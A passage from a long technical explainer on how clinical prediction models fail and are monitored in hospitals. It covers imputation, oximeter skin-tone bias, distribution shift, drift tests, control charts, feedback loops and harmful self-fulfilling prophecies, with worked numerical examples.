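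Many models need a number for every input, so developers fill gaps with estimates, a step called imputation. Some use the average of the recorded values. Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, used the middle of the normal range, which treats a test that nobody ordered as if it had come back normal. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, repeated the patient's last measurement or, if there was none, used the next one. A live system cannot use a result that does not exist yet, so an evaluation can overstate performance if any of the filled-in values were measured after the prediction.

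Imputation can also hide errors for particular patients. In a hypothetical group with no recorded body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height), a third of patients have a BMI of 22 and a 20% risk of high blood pressure, a third have a BMI of 30 and a 40% risk, and a third have a BMI of 40 and a 60% risk. If the developer fills every gap with 30, the model predicts a 40% risk for all of them. The average prediction is right, so the model looks well calibrated for this group, although it underestimates the risk for the third with a BMI of 40 by 20 percentage points. Breaking the results down by BMI would not reveal the error, because these patients' BMIs were not recorded.

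Missing values can also carry information. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (Schwabe, Becker and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of MIMIC-III that found a link between how often a measurement was missing and the patient's diagnosis. Nestor and colleagues let their models use this information by marking which values staff had measured and how long ago. This can raise a model's score, but the pattern comes partly from staff habits. If a hospital starts ordering a test for everyone, a missing result no longer means that a doctor thought the test unnecessary.

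Repeated records give some patients more weight than others. The dataset that Martins and colleagues used has 163,396 pairs of oxygen measurements from 34,252 patients. About 18% of the patients died in hospital, but 24% of the pairs came from patients who died, probably because sicker patients have more blood tests. A score calculated over all the pairs therefore reflects a sicker population than the hospitals treated. Exact duplicates can also inflate the score if one copy ends up in the training set and the other in the test set, because the model can do well by memorizing the record.

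Simple checks can find impossible values, such as a negative BMI, but not plausible errors, such as a BMI of 37 recorded as 27. If such errors are equally common in the test set, they lower the score a little, but nobody can tell which predictions they affected.

Measuring devices also add errors. Schwabe and colleagues distinguish bias, a consistent error in one direction, from noise, which is random scatter around an average. They warn that a model trained on data with little noise may perform poorly when used on noisier data.

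Suppose a blood test averages two units higher in patients with a disease than in those without it, and the results in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A model that flags everyone above the midpoint has a sensitivity and specificity of 84% and an AUROC of 0.92. If a clinic uses a cheaper analyser that adds random errors with a standard deviation of one unit, sensitivity and specificity fall to 76% and the AUROC to 0.84. The published AUROC is still 0.92 because the developer's test data came from the better analyser. Removing noisy records from a test set can therefore make the score less realistic.

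### The Bradford diabetes study

*The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety* (Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023) examines the harm that such faults could cause in a system for patients with type 2 diabetes. The system predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of high blood pressure, to help a clinician decide whether to treat. Its training data came from Connected Bradford, a database of patient records from an English city. The dataset covered over 42,000 visits and had over 14,000 features, or types of recorded information. A typical feature was missing more than half its values.

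The researchers kept 20 frequently recorded features related to diabetes and deleted duplicate and mistyped records. They filled in missing values by bag imputation, which trains additional models to predict each missing value from the values that are present. BMI had the most influence on the system's predictions.

They then adapted a method from the chemical industry called a hazard and operability study. Engineers take a list of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "early", and ask how the flow of material through a plant could deviate in each of those ways and what harm might follow. Ryan Conmy and colleagues treated the training data as the flow. For BMI, their analysis included these possibilities:

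| Guideword | Fault in the training data | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| No | No patients from one ethnic group | The system is neither trained nor tested for a group that may have a higher genetic risk |
| Part of | BMI missing from some records | Imputation leads to poor predictions for patients with a high or low BMI |
| More | Too many patients with a high BMI | Predictions are less accurate for patients with a low BMI |
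| Early | BMI out of date by the time of diagnosis | The system underestimates the risk of high blood pressure |

A test score would not reveal the first fault at all. If the clinics had no patients from an ethnic group, the test set would have none either, so the test could not record any mistakes about them. Out-of-date measurements would be equally common in the training and test sets, so the problem might appear only in a clinic that weighs patients on the day of the visit and gives the system more recent values than it learned from.

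The analysis also separated errors by the harm they could do, whereas accuracy counts every error equally. A patient wrongly labeled low-risk may go without treatment and have a heart attack or stroke, while one wrongly labeled high-risk may take unnecessary drugs, with side effects that range from dizziness to dangerous swelling.

The researchers published no performance figures for the system, so their analysis identifies ways it could fail without showing how often it does. They could not examine all 14,000 features, and a rarely recorded feature would have dropped out before the analysis began, even if it mattered to a few patients. Some of their remedies are hard to apply because expert review of such a large database would need some automation, and showing clinicians similar past patients raises privacy problems. They found no way to correct values that are plausible but wrong.

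Wrong values can even change which features look important. In *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines* (2025), Khademi, Tuttle and colleagues trained models to predict dementia from the earlier diagnoses of 6,794 people, then randomly changed between 5% and 30% of the diagnosis entries from present to absent or the reverse. Accuracy and AUROC fell in all three types of model they tried. With 5% of the entries changed, one model's weight for the most influential group of diagnoses fell from 0.98 to 0.37, and its weight for the fourth most influential group fell from 0.83 to 0.05.

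This is a harsher test than most records would provide. If 1% of patients have a condition, switching 5% of entries at random creates about five false cases for every real one. Hospital staff are more likely to leave out a diagnosis than to invent one, as with the missing potassium codes in Toronto. But the experiment shows that moderate errors in the data can reorder a list of a model's most important features, so such a list is weak evidence that the model is sound.

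### A device that misreads some patients

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the devices tend to give higher readings in patients with darker skin. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. They tested five oximeter models that the National Health Service had given people for home use during the COVID-19 pandemic, and compared 11,018 readings with blood samples taken at the same time. They measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity.

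At the same blood oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin, depending on the device. This small difference had a large effect on missed cases. The home scheme told people to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. When the blood sample showed 92% or less, the device still read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements for patients with lighter skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for those with darker skin.

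A small bias matters this much because many patients are close to the threshold. If a patient's true level is 92% and a device's readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 16% of the readings will be above 94%. If the device also reads 1.5 points too high on average, that share rises to 40%.

The industry's usual accuracy measure did not reveal the problem. It combines errors in both directions into a single typical error size, and Martin and colleagues found no consistent relationship between this figure and skin tone. All five devices read too low when oxygen was high and too high when it was low. Readings shifted upward in patients with darker skin, which made the harmless errors at high oxygen levels smaller and the dangerous errors at low levels larger. The current international standard relies on this accuracy measure and requires tests on only ten people,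 with no rule about their skin tone.

The patients were critically ill, and poor circulation in their fingers may have increased the bias. The devices were also cheap models for home use, so the exact figures do not apply to hospital equipment. But Martins and colleagues, who studied records from American intensive care units, cite earlier research in which oximeters missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients.

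Martins and colleagues tested how these errors affect a model. Their data paired each oximeter reading with a blood sample from the previous five minutes. They trained two versions of a model to predict death in hospital, one with the oximeter readings and one with the blood results, and kept everything else the same.

Among patients whose oximeter readings were at least 3 points too high, the version that used those readings identified 59% of the patients who died, compared with 63% for the version that used blood results. The oximeter version was more accurate overall on these patients because it predicted survival more often and most of them survived. Where the oximeter had read too low, the pattern reversed. AUROC hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that score would have had little reason to worry about the device.

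The study did not find a statistically significant loss for Black patients as a group. Race is only a rough guide to skin tone, and the models also used many other measurements, which may have limited the effect of misreadings. The results show that a misreading can cause a model to miss a patient at risk, but not how much this adds to racial differences in care.

Leaving race out of a model's inputs does not remove the effect of a biased oximeter. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, matched 844 Black and 844 White intensive-care patients by age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness, and trained models to tell the two groups apart. The AUROC was 0.72 with heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings, and fell to 0.60 when the researchers replaced the oximeter readings with oxygen levels measured through a line in an artery. A clinical model could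 use the racial information in these inputs to correct for the oximeter's bias or to repeat unequal treatment in the records, and the experiment does not show which is more likely.

If an oximeter read 2 points too high for everyone, a model could learn to correct for it and nobody would be worse off. The harm comes from errors that differ between patients. A constant error also becomes harmful if the hospital buys a different device, because the model will keep correcting for an error that is no longer there.

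### Kinds of distribution shift

A new oximeter is one cause of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. If *x* is again what the software receives about a patient and *y* the truth, a shift means that the joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) has changed. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, define three types. Covariate shift is a change in P(*x*), prior probability shift is a change in P(*y*), and concept shift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the chance of a condition or outcome given the same recorded details. In a hospital, these changes have several practical causes:

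| What changes | Example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| The patients | A model built on younger adults is used in a hospital for older people | P(*x*) |
| The frequency of disease | An alert moves from intensive care to general wards | P(*y*) |
| Medical practice | A new treatment lowers the death rate | P(*y* \| *x*) |
| The recording system | New software gives heart rate a different code | P(*x*), and often P(*y* \| *x*) |

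Real events often cause several of these changes at once. The COVID-19 pandemic introduced a new disease, changed which patients were in hospital and altered how doctors treated them. As *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (2022) points out, a model trained on COVID-19 patients before there was a vaccine would dangerously overestimate the risk of death afterwards.

An alert can become much less useful when the disease it detects is less common, even if its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same. Suppose a hospital moves an alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity from a unit where 10% of patients have the condition to a ward where 2% do. The share of alerts that are correct would fall from about 47% to about 14%.

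| In 1,000 patients | 10% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% |

The last row gives the alert's precision, which falls as the condition becomes rarer, just as the share of correct positive labels did in the Dublin example.

Staff deal with about one false alert for every correct one in the first unit but six on the ward, where they may start to ignore the alert. The model's predicted risks would also be too high on the ward. A group of patients there with a predicted risk of 47%, based on the first unit, would have a true risk of about 14%.

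The ward's figures resemble real ones from the Boston-area study of Epic's newer sepsis model, in which Tuttle and colleagues found sepsis in 3.3% of hospital stays. Counting each stay once, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, but only 14.5% of its alerts were correct. If the prevalence had been 10%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 36% of the alerts would have been correct.

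The calculation assumes that patients with the condition are equally easy to recognise in both places. Where a disease is rarer, cases are often milder or at an earlier stage, so sensitivity may fall as well.

### Shifts that researchers have measured

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the original Epic sepsis model in four American health systems around the start of the pandemic. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

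| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | more than doubled |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have been a rate of 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from changes in the patients who remained or were newly admitted.

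The University of Michigan switched off its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained about how many there were. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct, and many of the patients were very ill. But hospitals had designed their response to these alerts mainly for bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong treatment for a patient with COVID-19.

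A change of software can harm a model's performance more than a change in patients. In 2008, the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-III replaced its intensive-care record system. Heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045, and every other measurement also got a new number. A model that used the old numbers would treat these measurements as missing.

Nestor and colleagues obtained the true year of each admission and tested models on 21,877 intensive-care stays in date order. The AUROC for predicting death fell by as much as 0.29. Most models did not recover quickly even when the researchers retrained them each year on all the earlier records, because those records still came mostly from the old system. When experts grouped the 181 measurements into 68 clinical categories, which put both codes for heart rate in the same category, the largest fall was only 0.06.

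Most research on MIMIC-III could not have detected the problem. To protect privacy, the public version shifts each patient's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200, so researchers cannot train a model on earlier patients and test it on later ones. A random split puts records from both systems into the training and test sets. The model then learns both sets of codes and gets a score that no hospital could have achieved in 2008, when only the old records were available for training.

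In October 2015, American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which increased the number of diagnosis codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (2023) followed models for heart failure and stroke trained on data through 2013. Their AUROC declined gradually, then fell rapidly between October and December 2015.

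Fernández-Narro and colleagues found a similar break in MIMIC-IV, a newer dataset from the same Boston hospital, even after they had grouped the old and new codes into common chapters. The years before and after the switch formed two distinct clusters, both in the data and in the performance of models that predicted death. The dates in that dataset are accurate only to within about a year, so the loss cannot be tied to a particular month. Together with the sharp fall in late 2015, this finding suggests that grouping codes reduces the damage but does not always prevent it.

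Subasri and colleagues studied more ordinary changes in the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their models predicted whether a patient on a general medical ward would die within two weeks. Models built at academic hospitals transferred well to community hospitals, but those built at community hospitals did not transfer well to academic ones. This second transfer lowered the AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07 while average precision fell by 0.26, so whether the transfer looked successful would have depended on which score was used.

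At one of the Toronto hospitals, staff began to order fewer of two blood tests: BNP, which helps diagnose heart failure, and D-dimer, which helps rule out blood clots. The AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease and, after the change in BNP testing, by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The software had not changed, and the patients may not have changed either, but the model had fewer test results and more values had to be imputed.

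Some changes did little harm. Two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive version in 2015, and the researchers detected no shift. In Toronto, a slow decline in orders for an old test did more harm than the new laboratory method, though it sounds less serious. It is therefore hard to predict from a description of a change whether it will worsen a model's performance.

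### Does external validation solve the problem?

External validation, a commonly proposed remedy, tests a model on data from hospitals that had no part in building it. It finds failures that internal tests miss, as in Michigan's evaluation of the original Epic sepsis model. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiology, in which 81% performed worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUROC. A developer who has done no external validation therefore has good reason to expect a lower score elsewhere.

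A good external result is weaker evidence because it covers only the hospitals tested. If a model works at four randomly chosen hospitals, the calculation used for rare errors shows, with 95% confidence, only that it would fail at fewer than about 53% of hospitals. To bring that limit below 10%, it would have to work at all of 29 randomly chosen hospitals. The four health systems in the study of the updated Epic model were a small share of its users and not a random sample.

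A model's overall results also depend on the mix of patients in the test. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) describes software that screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. If such software had a sensitivity of 95% on good photographs and 60% on poor ones, its overall sensitivity would be 91.5% in an external test where 10% of the photographs were poor. In a clinic with an old camera, where 80% were poor, it would be 67%. The developer could report results separately for good and poor photographs, but only if someone had recorded the image quality or thought to check it.

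External hospitals may also have the same faults as the original one. All five oximeters in the English study gave higher readings for darker skin, so testing a model at a second hospital with similar devices would not expose the error. Finding it required a blood sample, which measures oxygen saturation more accurately. Similarly, a second hospital that fills in missing BMIs with an average will hide the same errors for its heaviest patients.

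The date of a test also limits what it can show. A model that used the old Boston item numbers could have passed a test at any hospital with the same record system in 2007 and still have failed in Boston a year later. Testing on several past years helps show how quickly performance declines under gradual change, but it cannot include a software replacement or an epidemic that has not happened yet.

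Training on more hospitals reduces some of these risks. In Toronto, models trained on all seven hospitals had an AUROC about 0.04 higher at both academic and community hospitals. But adding more community data during fine-tuning, a further round of training, made the model worse at academic hospitals, and results at one hospital were best when the researchers left out another hospital's data.

The most useful external validation is a test on recent patients at the hospital that plans to use the software. It reflects that hospital's devices, coding habits and mix of patients, and a poor result is a strong reason not to use the software there. But the test covers only the period before the software goes into use. A sepsis alert that passed such a test at Michigan in February 2020 would have been applied to a very different group of patients by April, so the hospital also needs to check the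 software's performance after switching it on.

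## Monitoring a recommender in use

Once a recommender is running, a hospital can immediately check the data going in and the advice coming out. It can see whether clinicians follow the advice within hours of its being given. It can measure whether the advice was correct only after the labels arrive, which may take months.

| What the hospital watches | When | What it can reveal | What it misses |
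|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | Missing values, new codes, a different mix of patients | A change in what the same inputs mean for a patient |
| Outputs | At once | A jump in alerts or in average predicted risk | Whether the alerts are correct |
| Clinicians' responses | Minutes to hours | Advice that clinicians reject | Mistakes that clinicians accept |
| Performance against labels | Minutes to months | A fall in accuracy | Errors that the labels share |

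Simple counts can catch sudden faults. A daily count of missing values would have exposed the Boston hospital's change of item numbers immediately. Detecting slower changes, or changes spread across many variables, requires a statistical test.

### A drift test step by step

Drift is distribution shift over time, and a drift test checks whether recent patients differ from earlier ones by more than chance would explain. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, used one on chest X-rays that works as follows:

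1. Take 200 X-rays from a reference period and 200 recent ones, and convert each image into a list of numbers that summarises it.
2. Average the lists in each group and calculate the distance between the two averages. The researchers first transform the numbers so that the averages also reflect differences in spread and shape.
3. Mix all 400 X-rays, divide them at random into two new groups of 200, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this 999 times.
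4. Count the random divisions, *b*, that gave a distance at least as large as the real one. The *p*-value is (1 + *b*)/1,000.
5. Raise an alarm if the *p*-value is below 0.05.

If 12 of the random divisions matched or exceeded the real distance, the *p*-value would be 0.013 and the test would raise an alarm. If nothing has changed, the real division is no different from a random one, so the test should give a false alarm about 5% of the time. On unaltered images, Badea and colleagues got one false alarm in 30 tests with one classifier and two in 30 with another. Both results are consistent with the intended rate, although 30 tests are too few to measure the actual rate precisely.

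False alarms accumulate when a hospital repeats the test. A weekly test would produce two or three a year, and weekly tests on 20 separate inputs would produce about one a week. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the test miss more real changes.

The test also needs enough patients. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, gradually replaced recent X-rays with X-rays of men. With 500 images from each period, their test never detected the change. With 4,000, it detected the change only after they had replaced 40% of the recent images. A small hospital could take months to collect 4,000 images. The test was also more sensitive to some groups than others. It detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an addition of patients over 65 only when it reached 30%.

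### Does drift predict a loss of performance?

Kore and colleagues also ran their drift test on real changes in 239,235 chest X-rays taken at an Ontario hospital system between 2016 and 2020. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, but the AUROC of a classifier for 14 common findings barely changed.

The classifier may have recognised those findings as well as before. COVID-19 was not one of them, so the score could not show whether the software was useful for the new disease. The labels may also have hidden a decline, because a program had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such a program as well as the classifier.

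Other evidence is mixed. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed software that predicts blood culture results in an emergency department. The share of patients admitted to hospital moved outside its normal range, but no performance measure did. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* concerns software that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. The drift test responded when the equipment manufacturer or patient age changed, and AUROC fell each time.

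Badea and colleagues altered 2,000 X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and ran two classifiers on the results. A drift test on the classifiers' internal summaries of the images raised an alarm in 97% of cases, while a test on their outputs did so in 52%. The researchers then changed the internal summaries in ways that mathematically could not affect any output. The test on the summaries raised an alarm all six times, and the test on the outputs never did.

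They also checked which signal best predicted how much worse a classifier became, and the answer depended on the performance measure. A shift in the average predicted probability best predicted a rise in the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. Predictions based on this shift had less than half the error of assuming an average loss. For a fall in AUROC, the same signal did worse than that assumption, and a test on the internal summaries did best.

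These changes were artificial, and both classifiers had an AUROC below the researchers' minimum of 0.75. Two better classifiers also triggered alarms on internal changes that affected no output. The findings of Badea and colleagues are therefore good reason to treat a drift alarm as a prompt to investigate, not as proof of harm.

The absence of an alarm from a drift test proves even less, because predictions can become wrong while the inputs stay the same. If a new treatment halves the death rate among patients with the same recorded details, the recommender will still predict the old, higher risk of death. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore proposes separate tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance. A drift test also compares recent data with data from an earlier period, so it cannot detect a fault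 present in both, such as a pulse oximeter that has always read too high for patients with darker skin.

### What agreement with the software means

Clinicians' responses can signal a problem before any label exists. If doctors suddenly start rejecting a recommender's doses for one drug, someone should check whether the units for that drug have changed. High agreement is harder to interpret, because the software may be right or clinicians may have stopped checking it.

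The UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, encountered this problem in the AI Airlock, a programme where it works with manufacturers to test ways of regulating medical AI. One project tested FAMOS, a monitoring dashboard from the company Newton's Tree, with commercial chest X-ray software at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow. FAMOS tracked image quality, the software's outputs and how often human readers agreed with them. The software's results did not affect patient care.

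The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) gives interim results for a dashboard that updated with little delay and detected real differences between the sites. Glasgow had twice as many image faults, such as jewellery left on during an X-ray. The Glasgow images also fell into four clusters, probably because they came from four hospitals.

Over time, readers in Glasgow agreed with the software more often, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly stable. All four Glasgow readers were trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning. Leeds had three radiographers with over ten years' experience and one trainee, all working normal hours. The MHRA's summary describes the Glasgow pattern as over-reliance on the software.

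That conclusion is plausible, but the data do not fully support it. With four readers at each site, one person could account for much of the trend, as the MHRA points out. The Glasgow readers were less experienced and more likely to be tired, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of inexperience and fatigue. They may also have learned when the software was reliable. Checking agreement on X-rays where the software was known to be wrong would help distinguish learning from over-reliance.

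The project also found no established method for deciding when a change in any of the three measures should prompt action. For agreement, one starting point is the rate expected if the reader and the software make their mistakes independently. If each is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases, that rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. An observed rate of 95% would then suggest that readers were following the software, but it could also mean that both found the same cases easy.

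### A control chart step by step

When labels arrive, a hospital needs to distinguish a real decline from ordinary variation. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend control charts, which factories have long used to detect production faults. One common type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, adds up small errors in the same direction.

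Suppose software predicts a patient's blood pressure 15 minutes ahead. Its errors normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres of mercury. The hospital wants to know if its predictions become too high, because staff could then miss a dangerous fall. After each patient, the hospital subtracts the actual pressure from the predicted pressure, subtracts a further 2.5 to allow for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, the hospital resets it to zero. A total above 25 triggers an alarm.

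| Patient | Error | Error minus 2.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.5 | 0 |
| 3 | +8 | +5.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | +1 | −1.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | +10 | +7.5 | 11.5 |
| 6 | +9 | +6.5 | 18.0 |
| 7 | +11 | +8.5 | 26.5 (alarm) |

No single error here would justify an alarm, but together they are unlikely to be due to chance. If errors are independent and follow a bell curve, these settings give about one false alarm per 940 patients. They detect a lasting shift of 5 millimetres after about ten patients, on average. A higher limit would give fewer false alarms but slower detection.

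Feng, Phillips and colleagues simulated a similar system with three charts, two for its inputs and one for the relationship between inputs and outcome. They set the false-alarm rate of each chart at 5%, so if the charts are independent, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is about 14%. They introduced a change at the 30th patient, and an alarm followed at the 35th.

A real hospital would often have to wait much longer to check a model's predictions. A prediction of blood pressure 15 minutes ahead can be checked almost at once, but a model that predicts 30-day survival has no complete labels for a month. A hospital that uses it for ten patients a day would use it for about 300 more before learning the first patient's outcome. The researchers suggest also tracking how well the model predicts five-day survival, which would cut that number to about 50. However, a model could get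 worse at predicting later deaths without getting worse at predicting early ones.

Many hospitals have the resources to check only a sample of cases, and a sample that no longer matches the hospital's patients can hide a decline in performance. In an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, software is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. A hospital whose patients are 90% men checks 90 men and ten women each month and finds an error rate of about 9%. If its patients become 90% women, the true error rate rises to about 19%, but a monthly check of 90 men and ten women still finds about 9%.

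### Labels with the same old faults

Labels collected during use usually come from the same record system as the original test data and have the same faults. If sepsis labels omit patients whom doctors never treated, monthly monitoring will omit them too. Because this error doesn't change, the score can remain stable for years.

Monitoring can also raise an alarm when recording habits change but the software does not. The diabetes entries in the Dublin maternity records became more reliable between 2020 and 2021, so even a perfect model would have seemed to improve. If the old habits had returned, the same model would have seemed to fail suddenly.

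A hospital can partly address this problem by having experts check a random sample of recent cases each month. The sample will usually be too small to catch rare dangerous errors, but it can show whether the score changed because of the software or because of the labels.

### When advice changes the outcome

Monitoring has a further problem that a test on old records does not, because the software's advice can change the labels. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, discuss a model that predicts which patients will need to return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians who see a high risk can book an early follow-up appointment, which may change whether the patient needs to return.

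Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would be readmitted without extra help, and follow-up appointments prevent half of those readmissions. The records then show 20 readmissions, so the model's precision appears to be 20% instead of 40%. A hospital that relied on this figure might switch off software that had helped prevent 20 readmissions. Feng, Phillips and colleagues point out that the more effective such software is, the faster its performance will appear to decline.

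A recommender's advice can also make its predictions look better than they are. Faust and colleagues (2024) describe a Mayo Clinic model that estimates which patients need palliative care by predicting which will have a palliative care consultation. If a high score leads the team to see a patient, the consultation counts as a correct prediction whether or not the patient needed it.

The most reliable solution is to hide the predictions from clinicians for a small random group of patients. Their outcomes show how accurate the model is when nobody acts on its predictions. But this withholds warnings that might help some of those patients, so a hospital would need an ethical review first. The alternative is to adjust statistically for who received treatment. This has the same difficulty as off-policy evaluation, because the records must contain everything that influenced the clinicians' decisions,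 and for monitoring they must do so continuously.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compare three things to monitor: average performance, performance within chosen groups of patients, and whether predictions are too extreme for any group. The third is the most sensitive to change, but its alarms are hard to interpret because the problem might affect only a handful of patients or might have been there since the first day of use.

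### Harmful self-fulfilling prophecies

Software can also harm patients while its score improves. In the hypothetical example from the first section, a cancer model's predictions of poor outcomes led doctors to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyzes such cases mathematically.

The main example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre wants to reduce overtreatment, so it uses a model to predict survival and gives radiotherapy only to the patients likely to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. Those tumours also respond best to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped most.

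A hypothetical example shows how a model's score can change when a hospital acts on its predictions. The model divides 200 patients into two groups of 100, and at first everyone receives treatment. The hospital then withholds treatment from the group predicted to do badly.

| | Predicted to do well: survive | Predicted to do badly: survive | Total deaths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 70 | 0.66 |
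| Treatment withheld from the second group | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 90 | 0.75 |

Before the change, there are 130 survivors and 70 deaths, which make 9,100 pairs. The survivor has the better prediction in 80 × 50 = 4,000 pairs and the same prediction in 4,100, which count as half, so the AUROC is (4,000 + 2,050)/9,100, or about 0.66. Afterwards, there are 110 survivors and 90 deaths, which make 9,900 pairs. The survivor has the better prediction in 5,600 and the same prediction in 3,700, so the AUROC is about 0.75. The model's performance appears to have improved, although 20 more patients die.

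AUROC can also fall when patients do better. Suppose nobody is treated at first, and the two groups have the same survival rates of 80% and 50%. The hospital then starts treating the group predicted to do badly. If survival in that group rises to 70%, 20 fewer patients die, but the AUROC falls to about 0.57 because the two groups' survival rates are now closer.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUROC means in each situation:

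| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients predicted to do well | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients predicted to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only patients predicted to do badly | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only patients predicted to do badly | Harm | Benefit |

The table's conclusions follow because only one group's treatment changes in each case. In the first row, patients predicted to do well receive the same care as before, so if the gap between the groups widens, the others must be doing worse. This is true however accurate the model was on past records, so a good external validation offers no protection.

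The proof assumes that the model divides patients into just two groups, that earlier practice treated everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Hospitals rarely meet all three conditions, so they cannot use the table to interpret every change in a score. But in simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases with ordinary treatment effects, and in some of these the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. A rising AUROC is therefore not enough to show that a recommender is helping patients.

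### Why unchanged calibration can be a bad sign

A calibration chart, which compares predicted with observed survival, would have revealed the change in the first example. The model learned from treated patients and predicted 50% survival for the second group, but only 30% survived once the hospital withheld treatment.

Now suppose 50% of that group had still survived. Then the model made no difference to who lived, either because clinicians had ignored it and treated everyone as before or because the treatment had never improved survival in that group. Under the same assumptions as before, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated in use only if it changes no treatment or changes treatment only where that has no effect on the outcome.

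A hospital that sees unchanged calibration may conclude that the software is working well, when it may be having no effect on the outcome it predicts. However, the software can still help patients without changing calibration. Stopping a useless treatment can spare patients its side effects, which a survival model would not measure. Two changes can also cancel out, as when patients arrive sicker but receive better care.

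Lost calibration is also ambiguous. It can occur because the software has helped patients, because it has harmed them or because the patients have changed, so correcting it automatically is risky. If a developer updated the model in the example with the new records, the model would predict 30% survival for the second group. It would then be perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.75, but the hospital would continue to withhold a treatment that saved 20 lives in every 100.

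Developers can reduce this risk by building models that predict a patient's outcome with and without treatment. Such models need either trial data or records that capture every reason for past treatment decisions. Detecting the harm requires monitoring treatment decisions and patient outcomes as well as predictions.

### What the law requires

American law focuses on reporting harm. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, explains that manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices, and that hospitals have a narrower duty to report. These rules do not require anyone to keep measuring how accurate a recommender is. Many AI systems used in health care also fall outside the legal definition of a medical device.

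The FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already on the market, under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Coleman and Pencina (2025) note in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that the agency regards this power as limited and lacks the resources to use it much more. A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve in advance a plan for making and testing future updates. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and it was still working on standards in early 2026.

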